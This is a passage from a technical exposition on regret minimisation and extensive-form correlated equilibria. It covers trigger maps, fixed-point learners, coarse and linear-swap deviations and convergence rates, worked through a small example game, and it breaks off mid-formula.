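$$x'(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ does not include } \sigma]\; x(\tau) + x(\sigma)\, y(\tau).$$

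In words, we remove the probability from $\sigma$ and from everything that follows it, then add the same amount $x(\sigma)$ back along $\hat\pi_i$.

To write this as a matrix for the small game, list player 1's sequences in the order $\varnothing, a, b, ac, ad$, where $ac$ is short for $(J,c)$ and $ad$ for $(J,d)$. The trigger $(J,c)$ with continuation $d$, and the trigger $(I,b)$ with continuation $ac$, have the matrices

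$$M_{c\to d} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{b\to ac} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix keeps the first three entries unchanged and sends $(x(ac), x(ad))$ to $(0,\, x(ac)+x(ad))$. The right matrix turns the plan $b$, $(1,0,1,0,0)$, into the plan $ac$, $(1,1,0,1,0)$. It leaves $ac$ and $ad$ unchanged because they don't contain the trigger.

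These maps would not be linear if we described the player's strategy by the probabilities of the choices at each information set. If player 1 chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and $c$ with probability $q$, replacing $b$ by $ac$ changes the probability of $c$ at $J$ to $1-p+pq$, which contains the product $pq$.

The small game has ten of these maps with a pure continuation, three for each trigger at $I$ and two for each trigger at $J$. The maps "when advised $a$, continue with $ad$" and "when advised $c$, play $d$" have different triggers and different matrices, but they both send any given realisation plan to the same new plan. This is why $(I,a)$ and $(J,c)$ have the same regret of 4 in the four-round history.

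Let $g^t$ again be the vector of payoffs that the opponents' plans attach to each sequence in round $t$. The gain from a map $\phi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \langle g^t,\, \phi(x^t) - x^t\rangle,$$

and the regret of $\sigma$ is the largest gain among the maps with trigger $\sigma$. To compute it, we only need the products $g^t(\tau)\,x^t(\sigma)$, summed over the rounds. For the four-round history, these sums are as follows, with $\tau$ in the rows and $\sigma$ in the columns. The rows for $\varnothing$ and $a$ contain only zeros because the game never ends there.

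| | $\varnothing$ | $a$ | $b$ | $ac$ | $ad$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $ac$ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $ad$ | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each entry is the amount that $\tau$ would have earned in the rounds whose plan contained $\sigma$. The entries where row and column agree, 1, 0 and 0, are what player 1 actually earned. In the column for $b$, the best alternative would have earned 3 and player 1 earned 1, so the regret of $(I,b)$ is 2. The column for $\varnothing$ covers all rounds and gives the external regret, $6-1=5$.

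### Learning a map and playing its fixed point

Gordon, Greenwald and Marks described in 2008 how to turn an ordinary regret minimiser into one that minimises regret with respect to a set of maps. In each round $t$, the regret minimiser outputs a map $\phi^t$ instead of a strategy. The player then finds and plays a strategy $x^t$ that this map leaves unchanged, so $\phi^t(x^t) = x^t$. After the round, the regret minimiser receives the utility $\langle g^t, \phi(x^t)\rangle$ that each map $\phi$ would have earned.

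The proof takes one line. The external regret of the learner that chooses the maps is

$$\max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl( \langle g^t, \phi(x^t)\rangle - \langle g^t, \phi^t(x^t)\rangle \bigr) = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^T \bigl( \langle g^t, \phi(x^t)\rangle - \langle g^t, x^t\rangle \bigr),$$

because $\phi^t(x^t) = x^t$. The right side is the most the player could have gained by applying one fixed map in every round. If the set contains all the trigger changes, low external regret for the map learner therefore means low regret for every sequence.

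The payoffs that the map learner receives depend on $x^t$, and therefore on the learner's own output in the same round. The regret bounds of regret matching and CFR still apply, because both algorithms output mixtures instead of random draws and the bounds hold for every sequence of payoffs.

Farina and colleagues build the map learner from parts that the earlier sections have described. For each trigger $\sigma = (I,a)$, a separate copy of CFR works on the part of the tree from $I$ downwards and proposes a continuation $y_\sigma$. One more learner, which uses regret matching, proposes a weight $\lambda_\sigma$ for each trigger. The output is the weighted average

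$$\phi = \sum_\sigma \lambda_\sigma\, \phi_{\sigma \to y_\sigma}.$$

By the rule for choosing between branches, the regret of this combination is at most the regret of the weights plus the largest regret among the copies of CFR. In the small game, the four copies have six local learners in total, one for each local regret in the previous section. The copy for trigger $\sigma$ receives the payoffs $g^t(\tau)\,x^t(\sigma)$ from column $\sigma$ of the round's table, so its payoffs are small when the player's strategy rarely uses $\sigma$.

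### A fixed point by hand

Suppose the learner puts weight $\tfrac12$ on "$b$ instead of $a$", $\tfrac14$ on "$ac$ instead of $b$" and $\tfrac14$ on "$d$ instead of $c$". A strategy that the average map leaves unchanged must satisfy

$$x(a) = \tfrac14\bigl[x(a)+x(b)\bigr] + \tfrac14 x(a), \qquad x(ac) = \tfrac14\bigl[x(ac)+x(b)\bigr], \qquad x(ad) = \tfrac14 x(ad) + \tfrac14\bigl[x(ac)+x(ad)\bigr].$$

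Since $x(a)+x(b)=1$, we get $x(a)=\tfrac13$ and $x(b)=\tfrac23$, then $x(ac)=\tfrac29$ and $x(ad)=\tfrac19$. The map moves $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac16$ from $a$ to $b$ and $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac16$ back, so the movements cancel.

We could solve these equations from the top down because the new probability of a sequence depends only on the probabilities at information sets on the path to it. Farina and colleagues generalise this into a method that solves for the probabilities at one information set at a time. At each one, an already known amount of probability arrives from triggers higher up, and the rest moves between the actions there. Together these movements form a Markov chain with one state per action, and its stationary distribution is the player's mixture at that information set.

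In the example, half of the probability at $J$ moves to $b$, and an equal amount moves from $b$ to $c$. If we treat the second amount as replacing the first, $c$ keeps $\tfrac34$ of its probability and passes $\tfrac14$ to $d$, while $d$ passes half of its own to $c$. These movements balance when $c$ has probability $\tfrac23$, and multiplying by $x(a)=\tfrac13$ gives $x(ac)=\tfrac29$ as before.

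The whole computation takes time quadratic in the player's number of sequences, plus the time to find one stationary distribution per information set. For example, an information set with three actions requires finding the stationary distribution of a chain with three states.

### The guarantee and its dependence on the size of the game

Let $D$ be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs and $|\Sigma_i|$ the number of the player's sequences. Farina and colleagues prove that the regret of every sequence is at most

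$$2D\,|\Sigma_i|\,\sqrt T$$

when we measure it on the realisation plans $x^t$. Half of the bound comes from the copies of CFR and half from the learner that sets the weights.

A player who has to commit to a plan in each round draws one at random, going down the tree and choosing each action with the probability that $x^t$ gives it. The draws add luck, which averages out. With probability at least $1-\delta$, they raise the regret by at most $D\sqrt{8T\ln(1/\delta)}$. If all $n$ players use the method, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the equilibrium gap after $T$ rounds is at most

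$$\frac{D\,\bigl(2|\mathcal H| + \sqrt{8\ln(n/\delta)}\bigr)}{\sqrt T},$$

where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of nodes in the tree.

The term for the random draws needs a small correction. The proof bounds the effect of the draws for one map fixed in advance, then applies that bound to the best map in hindsight, which depends on the draws. The bound has to hold for all pure trigger maps at once, so $\delta$ must be divided by their number. This number appears only inside the logarithm, so the $\sqrt T$ rate does not change.

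The small game has $D=3$, five sequences and ten pure trigger maps. The main term is $30\sqrt T$, compared with about $8.5\sqrt T$ for the external regret of CFR. With 99% probability, the regret including the draws stays below about $52\sqrt T$, so the average regret is at most 0.01 after 27 million rounds. For three-player Leduc poker, with 7,687 sequences and payoffs that range over at most 39 chips, the main term alone guarantees an average regret of 0.1 chips only after about 36 trillion rounds. The bound establishes the rate but poorly predicts how long learning takes in practice.

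Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent*, reduce the dependence on the size of the game by applying a single rule, Hedge, to all maps. Hedge gives every pure trigger map a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned. Its regret depends on the logarithm of the number of maps, which is at most $X\ln A + \ln(XA)$ if the player has $X$ information sets with $A$ actions each. The regret then grows like $\sqrt{XT}$, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of moves per game. For Leduc, $\sqrt X$ is about 57, far below 7,687.

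Suppose each unit of gain doubles a map's weight. After the four-round history, the maps that replace $a$ by $b$ have weight $2^3=8$, and those that replace $b$ by $ac$ or $ad$ have weights 4 and $\tfrac12$. The probability moved from $a$ to $b$ equals the probability moved back when $8\,x(a) = 4.5\,x(b)$, so $x(a)=0.36$. At $J$, the weight on moving probability from $c$ to $d$ is 32 and the weight on moving it back is 16, which gives $x(ac)\approx0.15$ and $x(ad)\approx0.21$.

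A large game has too many maps to list, but Hedge needs only sums of their weights. If an action leads to two information sets, the sum over all combined continuations is the product of the sums for each set. Bai and colleagues use this to compute the average map from the bottom of the tree upwards in time proportional to $X^2A^2$. The player then finds its fixed point by the top-down method.

### Comparison with sampling plans by local rules

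The published proof for ICFR shows that the equilibrium gap tends to zero but gives no explicit rate. The fixed-point method has a rate and also removes the difficulty with the draws. The map learner receives payoffs for the realisation plan $x^t$, which the player computes before drawing a plan, so the draw does not affect what the player learns from the round as long as the opponents choose their plans without seeing the draw.

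A program that computes an equilibrium on its own can skip the draws while it runs. The mediator then picks a past round at random and draws each player's plan from that round's realisation plan. Payoffs are linear in $x^t$, so the bound of $2D|\Sigma_i|\sqrt T$ holds with certainty.

ICFR does less work per round, because it updates only one small learner per information set. For a player in three-player Leduc, the matrix of a map has about 59 million entries. The program doesn't have to store the matrix, because the weights $\lambda_\sigma$ and the continuations $y_\sigma$ describe the map completely. Each information set in Leduc has at most 18 triggers at or above it, so the continuations take at most about 138,000 numbers. ICFR still keeps far fewer numbers for its choices, and the method with linear maps has to run all its copies of CFR in every round.

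ICFR has fewer parts to program, but they still need care, as the preprint's error in choosing which learner to update shows. The fixed-point method needs more code, but each part is standard and replaceable. For example, any regret minimiser for tree-form decisions can replace CFR.

Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, combine features of the two methods. They keep one learner per information set, but each learner outputs probabilities instead of a drawn action. It weights each trigger's local regret by the probability that the current strategy sets off that trigger. In the example with $x(a)=\tfrac13$, the learner at $J$ gives weight $\tfrac13$ to the regrets for switching between $c$ and $d$ after $a$, and $\tfrac23$ to the regrets for playing on from $J$ after the advice $b$. It computes its mixture by solving a small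 fixed-point problem over the actions at $J$, so the method doesn't need a fixed point for the whole game.

Ignoring logarithms and factors for the length of the game, the number of rounds this method needs for a gap of $\epsilon$ grows like $XA/\epsilon^2$, compared with $X^2A^2/\epsilon^2$ for the method of Farina and colleagues. Song and colleagues also bound a stricter measure that lets a player combine triggers, as long as none follows another on the same path. In the four-round history this measure is 9, the gain from the combined switches.

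### Faster rates when all players learn together

No learning rule can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ against an opponent who can choose payoffs to hurt the learner. The bounds improve if all players use suitable learning rules, because their strategies then change gradually and the payoffs of one round are a good prediction of the next round's.

Optimistic learning rules use this prediction. A common version chooses the next strategy as

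$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_x \Bigl\{ \Bigl\langle x,\; u^t + \sum_{s=1}^{t} u^s \Bigr\rangle - \frac1\eta \mathcal R(x) \Bigr\},$$

where $u^s$ is the vector of payoffs in round $s$. The function $\mathcal R$ keeps the strategy from jumping between extremes, and the learning rate $\eta$ determines how strongly the rule reacts to payoffs. The last payoff counts twice, once as part of the past and once as a forecast. At $J$, the four-round history gives $c$ a total of 6 and $d$ a total of 4. Player 2 picked L in round 4, so the rule adds another 3 for $c$ and works with 9 and 4.

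The regret of such a rule satisfies

$$\text{Reg}^T \le \alpha + \beta \sum_t \|u^{t+1}-u^t\|^2 - \gamma \sum_t \|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2.$$

The middle term grows when the payoffs change a lot, and the last term reduces the bound when the player's strategy changes. Typically $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/\eta$ and $\beta$ to $\eta$.

This bound improves on $\sqrt T$ even without its last term. If every player's strategy moves by about $\eta$ per round, payoffs also change by about $\eta$, and the bound becomes roughly $1/\eta + \eta^3 T$. With $\eta = T^{-1/4}$, both terms equal $T^{1/4}$. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* reaches this rate for the regret of a sequence, so the equilibrium gap shrinks like $T^{-3/4}$.

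Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, improve the rate to $\log T$ by using the last term. A player's payoffs change only because the opponents' strategies move. When the bounds are summed over all players, the negative terms therefore outweigh the middle ones if $\eta$ is small enough. This leaves a bound of order $\log T$ minus a multiple of the total movement.

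The regret over all trigger maps cannot be negative, because the maps include replacing an action with itself. The total movement is therefore at most of order $\log T$, and so is each player's middle term. This argument would fail for external regret, which can be negative.

The optimistic rule limits how fast the map $\phi^t$ changes, but the opponents' payoffs depend on its fixed point $x^t$, which can change much faster. Suppose the learner puts weight 0.001 on "$b$ instead of $a$", 0.002 on "$ac$ instead of $b$", and the rest on maps that change nothing. Then the fixed point has $x(a) = 0.002/0.003 = \tfrac23$. Swapping the two small weights changes each by only 0.001, but $x(a)$ falls to $\tfrac13$.

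Small relative changes in the weights have only a small effect on the solution. In the example, $x(a) = \lambda_b/(\lambda_a+\lambda_b)$, where $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ are the weights for the triggers $a$ and $b$. If both weights change by at most 1%, $x(a)$ changes by at most about 2%. Swapping the weights doubled one and halved the other, which is a large relative change.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that every entry of the fixed point is such a ratio, with a numerator and denominator whose degrees are at most polynomial in the size of the game. They choose $\mathcal R$ to be a sum of terms of the form $-\log x$, which keeps relative changes small. The earlier paper addressed the same problem by analysing the Markov chain at each information set more closely. This gave a bound polynomial in the size of the game, whereas direct extensions of known techniques gave an exponential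 one.

After a million rounds, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, $T^{1/4}$ is about 32 and $\ln T$ is about 14. These numbers leave out game-dependent factors, which can be much larger for the faster methods. According to Song and colleagues, the optimistic method with the $T^{1/4}$ rate needs at least about $X^4A^{4/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$ rounds in the worst case, while theirs needs about $XA/\epsilon^2$. For three-player Kuhn poker, with 12 information sets per player and two actions at each, the optimistic method has the better worst-case guarantee only for gaps below about 0.00001. In the experiments of Celli and colleagues, however, the gap fell roughly like $1/T$ although their method was not optimistic.

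*Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) still lists $\log T$ as the best rate for the regret of a sequence among bounds that are polynomial in the size of the tree, and extends that rate to all linear maps. The paper also lists a 2026 result by Mai for games in table form, where swap regret stays below a constant regardless of the number of rounds. Since swap regret is never smaller than the regret of a sequence, Mai's result also covers tree-form games written out as tables, but the constant grows with the number of plans.

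### Learning from sampled play

All these rules need the payoff vector $g^t$, which depends on the opponents' full plans. In most real games, a player sees only their own information sets, the actions they took there and their own payoff, so they have to estimate the rest of $g^t$ from a single play, usually by importance weighting. The player scales payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and subtracts them from 1 to get losses. If a sequence comes up, the player estimates its loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability that they would play that sequence. If it doesn't, the estimated loss is 0.

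Suppose player 1 plays $ac$ with probability $\tfrac29$ and the loss is 1. The estimate is 4.5 when $ac$ comes up and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 on average. For a sequence that the player uses once in a thousand rounds, the estimate would jump to 1,000 whenever the sequence comes up, which can disrupt learning.

Song and colleagues gave the first method that learns an approximate EFCE from sampled play with a guaranteed bound on the number of rounds. Each step of their algorithm uses several plays of the game, in which a player mixes their current strategy with a balanced exploration strategy. The exploration strategy favours actions that lead to many information sets. If one action leads to nine information sets at the depth of interest and another to one, the exploration strategy chooses the first with probability 0.9. To estimate the value of a deviation at a decision, the player follows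 their current strategy before that decision and explores there.

This takes $3mH^2$ plays per step for $m$ players who each move up to $H$ times, or 24 for two players with two moves each. The total number of plays needed for a gap of $\epsilon$ grows like $XA^2/\epsilon^2$, again ignoring logarithms and factors of $m$ and $H$. The method works well when all players cooperate in learning, but it does not suit a player facing an independent opponent, because opponents must keep their strategies fixed during each step. The strategies played for exploration also differ from those with low regret, so the player's actual earnings have no regret guarantee.

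Bai and colleagues need only one play per step, and their bound holds against any opponent. They apply their Hedge rule to estimated losses, adding a small number $\gamma$ to the probability before dividing by it. With $\gamma=0.05$, the estimate for the sequence that comes up once in a thousand rounds falls from 1,000 to about 20. The estimates are then too low on average, which makes rarely used sequences look better than they are and encourages the player to try them.

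The plain version of this rule has worst-case regret of order $X\sqrt{AT}$. A version that uses the balanced exploration strategy to adjust both the weights and $\gamma$ lowers this to $\sqrt{XAT}$, so reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes about $XA/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

Bai and colleagues note that this matches a known lower bound for external regret, up to logarithms and powers of $H$. The comparison requires the empty sequence to count as a trigger, but their definition leaves it out for convenience. Without it, the external regret can be larger than the regret of any sequence. In the four-round history, for example, the external regret is 5 and the largest regret of any sequence is 4.

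In three-player Leduc, $XA/\epsilon^2$ is about a million for a gap of 0.1 on Song and colleagues' payoff scale. The bound also contains a factor $H^4$, which is 1,296 for a player who acts up to six times per game, so the guarantee applies only after more than a billion rounds. Song and colleagues leave experiments with their method to future work.

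## Weaker and stronger tests of past play

A player with no regret at any sequence may still have missed a profitable change of play. The regret of a sequence measures only the gain from waiting for a trigger and then switching to a fixed continuation. Other measures apply the approach of Gordon and colleagues to other sets of deviations, or rules for changing the player's plan. A set that contains another gives a test at least as strict.

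### Deciding before seeing the advice

Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, define the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE). The mediator again reveals advice move by move, but at each information set the player must decide whether to follow the next piece of advice before seeing it. A player who declines gets no further advice. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) compares this condition with that of an EFCE. In an EFCCE, following the advice must be at least as good as any other way of continuing, averaged over all cases in which play reaches information set $I$, whereas in an EFCE this must hold separately for each action the mediator may recommend at $I$.

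The matching regret pools all rounds in which the player's plan led to $I$:

$$R_{I,\text{coarse}}^T = \max_{\hat\pi_i \in \Pi_i(I)} \; \sum_{t:\, \pi_i^t \in \Pi_i(I)} \bigl( V_I^t(\hat\pi_i) - V_I^t(\pi_i^t) \bigr).$$

In the four-round history, every plan leads to $I$, so the coarse regret there is the external regret of 5. At $J$, only rounds 1 to 3 count. In those rounds $d$ would have earned 4 and player 1 earned nothing, so the coarse regret is 4. The largest regret of any sequence is 4, less than the coarse regret at $I$, so the weaker test can give the larger number. But the coarse regret at an information set never exceeds the sum of the regrets of the actions there, by the same argument that bounded external regret. So if no sequence has positive regret, no information set has positive coarse regret, and every EFCE is an EFCCE.

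The reverse fails in the three-round cycle $(ac,\text{L})$, $(ad,\text{R})$, $(bc,\text{L})$. The coarse regret is 0 at $I$ and $-2$ at $J$, but the sequence $(I,b)$ has a regret of 2. Player 1 would have gained by replacing $b$ with $ac$, but can make that change only after seeing the advice $b$.

### Does plain counterfactual regret minimisation reach the coarse equilibrium?

In an April 2020 preprint, Celli and colleagues incorrectly claimed to prove that if all players use CFR and draw a plan from their strategies in every round, the empirical frequency of play approaches the set of EFCCEs. The theorem would have been convenient if true, since poker programs already run CFR.

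The error arises because the preprint defines the regret at $I$ over all rounds, including those in which the player's plan avoids $I$. The proof then makes the mistake described earlier of using reach terms that start at the root, which matters here because those terms can give the wrong continuation value in those rounds.

For example, suppose the history has eight rounds, $b$ pays 2.5 in the small game, and player 2 gets the same payoff at every end position.

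| Joint plan | Rounds | Earned in total | $c$ at $J$ | $d$ at $J$ | Own choice at $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(ac,\text{L})$ | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| $(ad,\text{L})$ | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $(bd,\text{R})$ | 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 20 | 18 | 4 | 19 |

Always playing $b$ would also have earned 20, and $ac$ and $ad$ would have earned 18 and 4, so the regret at $I$ is 0. At $J$ it is $18-19=-1$. By the preprint's theorem, the history should be an exact EFCCE. But a player who obeyed until play reached $J$ and then always chose $c$ would have earned 18 instead of 15 in the first six rounds. The regret at $J$ does not show this loss because it also counts two good choices of $d$ that player 1 planned in rounds with $b$ but never made.

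This history refutes the theorem about regret, but it does not show that CFR would ever produce such play. Morrill and colleagues give evidence that it can, using an extension of a game by Lloyd Shapley. Two players choose Rock, Paper or Scissors, and both lose if they choose the same. Player 1 then privately predicts whether player 2 chose Rock. A correct prediction of Rock earns a bonus $\beta$, and a correct prediction of "not Rock" earns $\beta/3$.

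Play in Shapley's game usually cycles through the six pairs of different moves. Suppose each pair takes up a sixth of the rounds. After player 1 chooses Rock, CFR evaluates the prediction by how often player 2 chooses Rock over all rounds, which is one third of the time. Predicting Rock then seems to earn $\beta/3$ and predicting "not Rock" only $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac{\beta}{3} = \tfrac{2\beta}{9}$, so CFR learns to predict Rock. But player 2 never plays Rock in the rounds when player 1 does, so a coarse trigger at this information set gains $\beta/3$ in each of those rounds. When Morrill and colleagues ran CFR on this game, the gain from the best coarse trigger stopped shrinking, whether the players updated their strategies at the same time or in turn.

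Celli and colleagues dropped the coarse equilibrium from the title of the version they published later in 2020. Their rule for the regret of sequences, ICFR, still reaches that equilibrium because every EFCE is an EFCCE.

### Changes that return to the plan

CFR limits the gain from a different set of deviations, which Morrill and colleagues call blind counterfactual deviations. In each one, the player makes whatever moves lead to a target information set, takes a chosen action there, and follows the original plan everywhere else. In the small game the four deviations are "play $a$, then whatever the plan names at $J$", "play $b$", "play $a$, then $c$" and "play $a$, then $d$". Over the four-round history they gain 2, 3, 5 and 3. CFR keeps these gains low because each is at most the sum of the positive immediate counterfactual regrets at the target and at the information sets on the way to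 it. If CFR uses internal-regret learners, it also limits the gain from deviations in which the player sees the plan's action at the target before replacing it.

These deviations can yield gains that the regret of a sequence does not count. In another of Morrill and colleagues' examples, player 1 privately picks normal or upgraded seats for two people at no extra cost, and both players then choose event X or Y without seeing the other's choice. Player 1 earns 2 if both go to Y, 1 if both go to X and 0 otherwise. Upgraded seats add 1 to each player's payoff when they meet. Suppose player 1 always takes normal seats, and the players meet at Y in half of the rounds and at X in the other half. Player 1 then earns 1.5 on average, but would earn 2.5 by upgrading and still following the plan's choice of event.

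No sequence has any regret in this history. A player who switches at the trigger "normal seats" must commit to one event for all rounds. Upgrading and always going to Y earns 3 half the time, for an average of 1.5, while always going to X earns 1. The history is an EFCE, yet player 1 could gain 1 per round by deviating and then returning to the plan.

The two sets are therefore incomparable, and Revan MacQueen pointed out a weakness of the blind counterfactual deviations. Consider a game in which player 1 chooses Left, which ends the game with a payoff of 1, or Right. After Right, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 1 sees this choice. Player 1 then loses 2 by choosing Left and wins 2 by choosing Right. Suppose player 1 always starts with Left and plans Left at both later information sets, while player 2 alternates. A blind counterfactual deviation can correct only one of the two later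 plans, so it earns 2 in half of the rounds and $-2$ in the others. Its average of 0 is worse than the 1 that player 1 already gets, but always playing Right earns 2. The regret of the opening sequence is 1 per round, because its alternatives may change the plans in both branches.

Morrill and colleagues combined the advantages of these sets in their 2021 paper on efficient deviation types. At every information set, the player may follow the plan without looking at it, choose an action without looking, or look first and then choose. If the player may use these options in any order, there are far too many deviations, so the paper keeps those with three phases along a single path: follow the plan, then play fixed actions, then follow the plan again. Any phase may be empty. These are the partial-sequence deviations, and there are four types:

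- The blind type never looks at the plan's action before replacing it.
- The causal type looks once, when the player first leaves the plan.
- The counterfactual type looks once, at the last change before the player returns to the plan.
- The twice-informed type looks at both points.

There are relatively few paths of this kind. By the paper's rough count, a player with $n$ information sets, at most $A$ actions at each and at most $d$ earlier decisions on any path has $d\,A^3 n$ twice-informed deviations. For three-player Leduc poker, that is about 440,000. There are roughly $A^{n+1} n$ trigger deviations with a full continuation, and in the same game that number has more than 1,500 digits.

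Both papers originally claimed, incorrectly, that counterfactual deviations cover every fixed plan and that partial-sequence deviations cover every trigger deviation. MacQueen's game contradicts both claims, because it requires changes in two branches at once and these deviations follow a single path. The 2022 corrections by Morrill and colleagues add the condition that the player must have no regret from any information set onwards, which is the observable sequential rationality described in the earlier section on counterfactual regret. In MacQueen's game, playing Left at the later information sets violates this condition, since switching to Right there gains 4 whenever player 2's choice leads there. The learning rules remain valid after the correction, because CFR and its extensions already keep this regret low.

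Morrill and colleagues also give an algorithm, extensive-form regret minimisation, that works for any set of such deviations. It has one learner at each information set, which keeps a separate weighted total of regret for each thing a deviating player could remember of the earlier advice. The weight is the probability that the current strategy makes the remembered moves. In their benchmark games, larger sets of deviations usually led to better results. In games small enough to try both, the twice-informed type often did nearly as well as the full set of behavioural deviations.

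They also found that ICFR protects against causal partial-sequence deviations, a guarantee Celli and colleagues had not claimed. In the seating example, ICFR's learner at the first decision would compare normal and upgraded seats using the plan's own choice of event and find the missing gain of 1. A rule designed to keep the regret of sequences low may therefore avoid mistakes that this regret does not measure.

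*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) extends the measure in another way, by letting the player choose which rounds to examine. A group of rounds may depend on the player's own decisions and on outside facts such as the weather, but the number of groups must be polynomial. Before every round, the algorithm predicts the payoffs and plays the best plan for that prediction. It keeps the predictions correct on average within each group, so no fixed plan does much better on any group. The guarantee covers the regret of sequences and does not require perfect recall. It neither implies nor follows from the guarantees for the other efficient sets.

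### The student and the professor

All the deviations so far use only the advice on the path that the player takes. A game from von Stengel and Forges's 2008 paper shows what a player can lose by using only that advice. A student is good or bad with equal probability and knows which. The student sends signal X or Y, and a professor who sees only the signal accepts or rejects the student. The choice of signal doesn't itself affect the payoffs. An accepted student earns 4 if good and 6 if bad, and a rejected student earns 0. The professor earns 10 for accepting a good student, 0 for accepting a bad one and 6 for rejecting either.

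The mediator draws one of four joint plans with equal probability. The advice to the two types is independent, and the mediator tells the professor to accept only the signal it recommends to the good type.

| Good type sends | Bad type sends | Professor accepts | Student's expected payoff | If the bad type copied the good type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | 5 | 5 |
| X | Y | X | 2 | 5 |
| Y | X | Y | 2 | 5 |
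| Y | Y | Y | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | | 3.5 | 5 |

Suppose the players cycle through these four joint plans in order. Each type has its own information set, so the student has four non-empty sequences. The good student always gets in and has no regret. The bad student's plan names X in the first and third rounds of each cycle. With the chance weight of 1/2, X earns 3 in the first round and 0 in the third, while Y would earn 0 in the first and 3 in the third. Switching from X to Y therefore leaves the total unchanged, and the same holds for switching from Y to X. All of the student's regrets are 0 after each full cycle.

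The professor cannot gain by deviating either. In the two rounds of a cycle in which the plan accepts X, accepting earns $5+5=10$ and rejecting would earn $6+3=9$. In the two rounds in which it rejects X, a student who sends X is always bad, so accepting would earn nothing. The same holds for signal Y, so the history is an exact EFCE.

But the student's own record contains the missing information, because in every round the professor accepts the signal that the plan names for the good type. A bad student who sent that signal would always get in. Pollatos and Marchesi calculate that this would raise the student's expected total over $T$ rounds from $3.5T$ to $5T$. The regret of every sequence stays at 0 even though the student passes up $1.5$ per round.

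### All linear maps of realisation plans

Copying the good type's signal is a linear map. If $x$ is the student's realisation plan, the new plan has

$$x'(\text{bad},\text{X}) = x(\text{good},\text{X}), \qquad x'(\text{bad},\text{Y}) = x(\text{good},\text{Y}),$$

and keeps the other entries. The result is always a valid realisation plan, because the two entries for the good type add up to 1. No trigger map can do this. A trigger map changes the entries at an information set using only the sequences that end there or on the way there, and the good type's decision is in a separate branch.

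Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, therefore allow as a deviation every linear map that turns realisation plans into realisation plans. They call the largest gain from such a map linear-swap regret. If all players keep it low, play approaches the set of linear-deviation correlated equilibria, which contains every normal-form correlated equilibrium and lies inside the set of EFCEs. The student game has an EFCE that is not a linear-deviation correlated equilibrium, and a computer search found a game with a linear-deviation correlated equilibrium that is not a normal-form correlated equilibrium, so both inclusions are strict.

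The main difficulty is describing the set of maps. A sequence is terminal if the player has no further decision after it, and the terminal entries of a realisation plan determine all the others. A map therefore needs only one column of numbers for each terminal sequence, and its output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of $x$. If the player has a single decision, each column may be any strategy. If the player has decisions in separate branches, the columns belonging to one decision must each contribute the same amount of probability to every part of the output, and the contributions of the different branches must add up to a complete strategy.

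In the student's copying map, the good type's decision determines the whole strategy. The column for "good, X" is the strategy "always X", the column for "good, Y" is "always Y", and the columns for the bad type are 0. Farina and Pipis prove that conditions of this sort describe all linear maps, and that the number of conditions grows only with the square of the number of sequences $|\Sigma|$.

The learner again learns a map and plays a strategy that the map leaves unchanged, which it finds with a linear program. After each round, it moves the map's matrix a small step in the direction that would have earned more, then replaces the result with the nearest matrix that satisfies the conditions. Against any opponent, the linear-swap regret grows at most like $|\Sigma|^2\sqrt T$, and the computation per round is polynomial in the size of the tree.

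Farina and Pipis compared this method with the trigger-based one on three-player Kuhn poker with 13 ranks, over 20,000 rounds. Both methods made the average regret of sequences small, but only the new one made linear-swap regret small. Under the trigger-based method, linear-swap regret moved erratically and showed no sign of vanishing. The student's cycle was constructed to prove a point, but the poker runs show that players who learn only against triggers also miss such gains in ordinary play.

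Brian Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that the linear maps are exactly the deviations of a player who may ask the mediator for advice out of turn. The player makes real moves in the game and asks for advice along a separate, hypothetical path through their own decisions, which may run ahead of or behind the real moves. For example, a bad student can ask what a good student should send and then send it. The hypothetical path must be one that could happen, so the student cannot ask about both types. A trigger deviation is the special case in which the player asks only about the real position and stops asking after the trigger.

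A player can find the gain in the seating example this way too, by asking for advice as if they had taken normal seats and then using it in the upgraded ones. But linear maps don't include all the deviations of Morrill and colleagues, because a realisation plan doesn't record what the plan would do at information sets that its own moves avoid. Suppose the plan chooses normal seats but names a different event for each kind of seat. A player who upgraded and then returned to the plan would choose the event named for upgraded seats. No linear map could do the same, because that event isn't recorded in the realisation plan.

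Pollatos and Marchesi improved the rate in November 2026. If all $n$ players use their rule, every player's linear-swap regret is at most of order

$$n^2 M^4 \log T,$$

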